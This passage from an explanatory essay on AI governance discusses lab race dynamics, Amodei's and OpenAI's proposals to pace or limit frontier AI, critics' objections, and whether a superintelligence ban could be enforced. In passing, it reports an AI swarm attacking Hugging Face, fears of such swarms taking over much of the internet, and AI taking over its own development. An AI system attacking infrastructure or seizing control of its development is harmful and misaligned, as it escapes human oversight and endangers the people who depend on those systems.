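All these practices take time, and even if alignment turned out to be easy, a company might not do the work before its rivals launched. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, doesn't expect developers to fail if they only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect. Critics reply that this trusts companies to be careful even when it's expensive. Developers can also leave out a simple safeguard because earlier machines didn't need it. The steam vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 reportedly had no brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and hit a wall.

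Suppose each of two companies could reduce the risk of disaster from 20 to 5 percent by spending an extra year on alignment. If only one waits, it gives up its lead and the risk stays at 20 percent, because the other builds superintelligence first. So neither wants to wait unless it can be sure that the other will.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice*. They found that the danger can increase when there are more competitors, or when competitors know how far along the others are. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. This is a problem for plans for companies to share their progress. Sharing is more likely to help if there is also a limit that everyone has to obey.

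### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such limits in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had concluded that AI was speeding up its own development, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Under his proposal, companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Democratic countries would next coordinate standards and limits on speed, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

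He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave, so he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In Cotra's model, a tenfold increase in research labour would make each extra year about as productive as three years without the increase. That applies only to the parts of alignment research that AI can do well.

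In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic has delayed initial training of its new frontier models by six weeks, which is 6 to 12 percent of the year or two he wants.

OpenAI published its own proposal hours later, calling for industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would set them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies' perplexity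 figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because much of the recent progress has come from reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Critics object to the people in charge as much as to the plan. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the industry should police itself, and Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, even the evaluators Amodei promised haven't received full employee-like access, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

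The most common objection to delay is that China would catch up. Anthropic has warned of a future in which authoritarian governments overtake America and set the rules for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, so it can take some caution without losing its lead. This argument is persuasive for a delay of months, but less so for a delay of many years.

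Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems keen on a slowdown. President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Not building it

Not building a superintelligence avoids the problem of containing or aligning one. A ban also keeps the choice open, since people could still build one later, while building one too early may permanently take that choice away. Supporters add that a ban needn't cover narrower AI, which could still help find medicines.

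OpenAI's leaders now say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, though they don't say that people face that choice. Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first, AI's benefits are enormous, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes it can be built safely or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China. The answer would show whether Amodei opposes a pause only because he fears losing the race or also because he wants to build superintelligence.

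Waiting to build a superintelligence would delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long ban would mean more deaths like his if nothing short of a superintelligence could find the cures in time. Nobody can say how many, because narrower AI might find most of the cures.

A ban also needs a clear definition of what is forbidden and a way to catch people who cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history for almost two decades. AI is easier to monitor than germ weapons in one respect, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres full of chips that few companies can make. But suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. After five years,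 a forbidden system would need less than half a percent of the computing it needs today (1/3⁵), and inspectors would have to find much smaller data centres.
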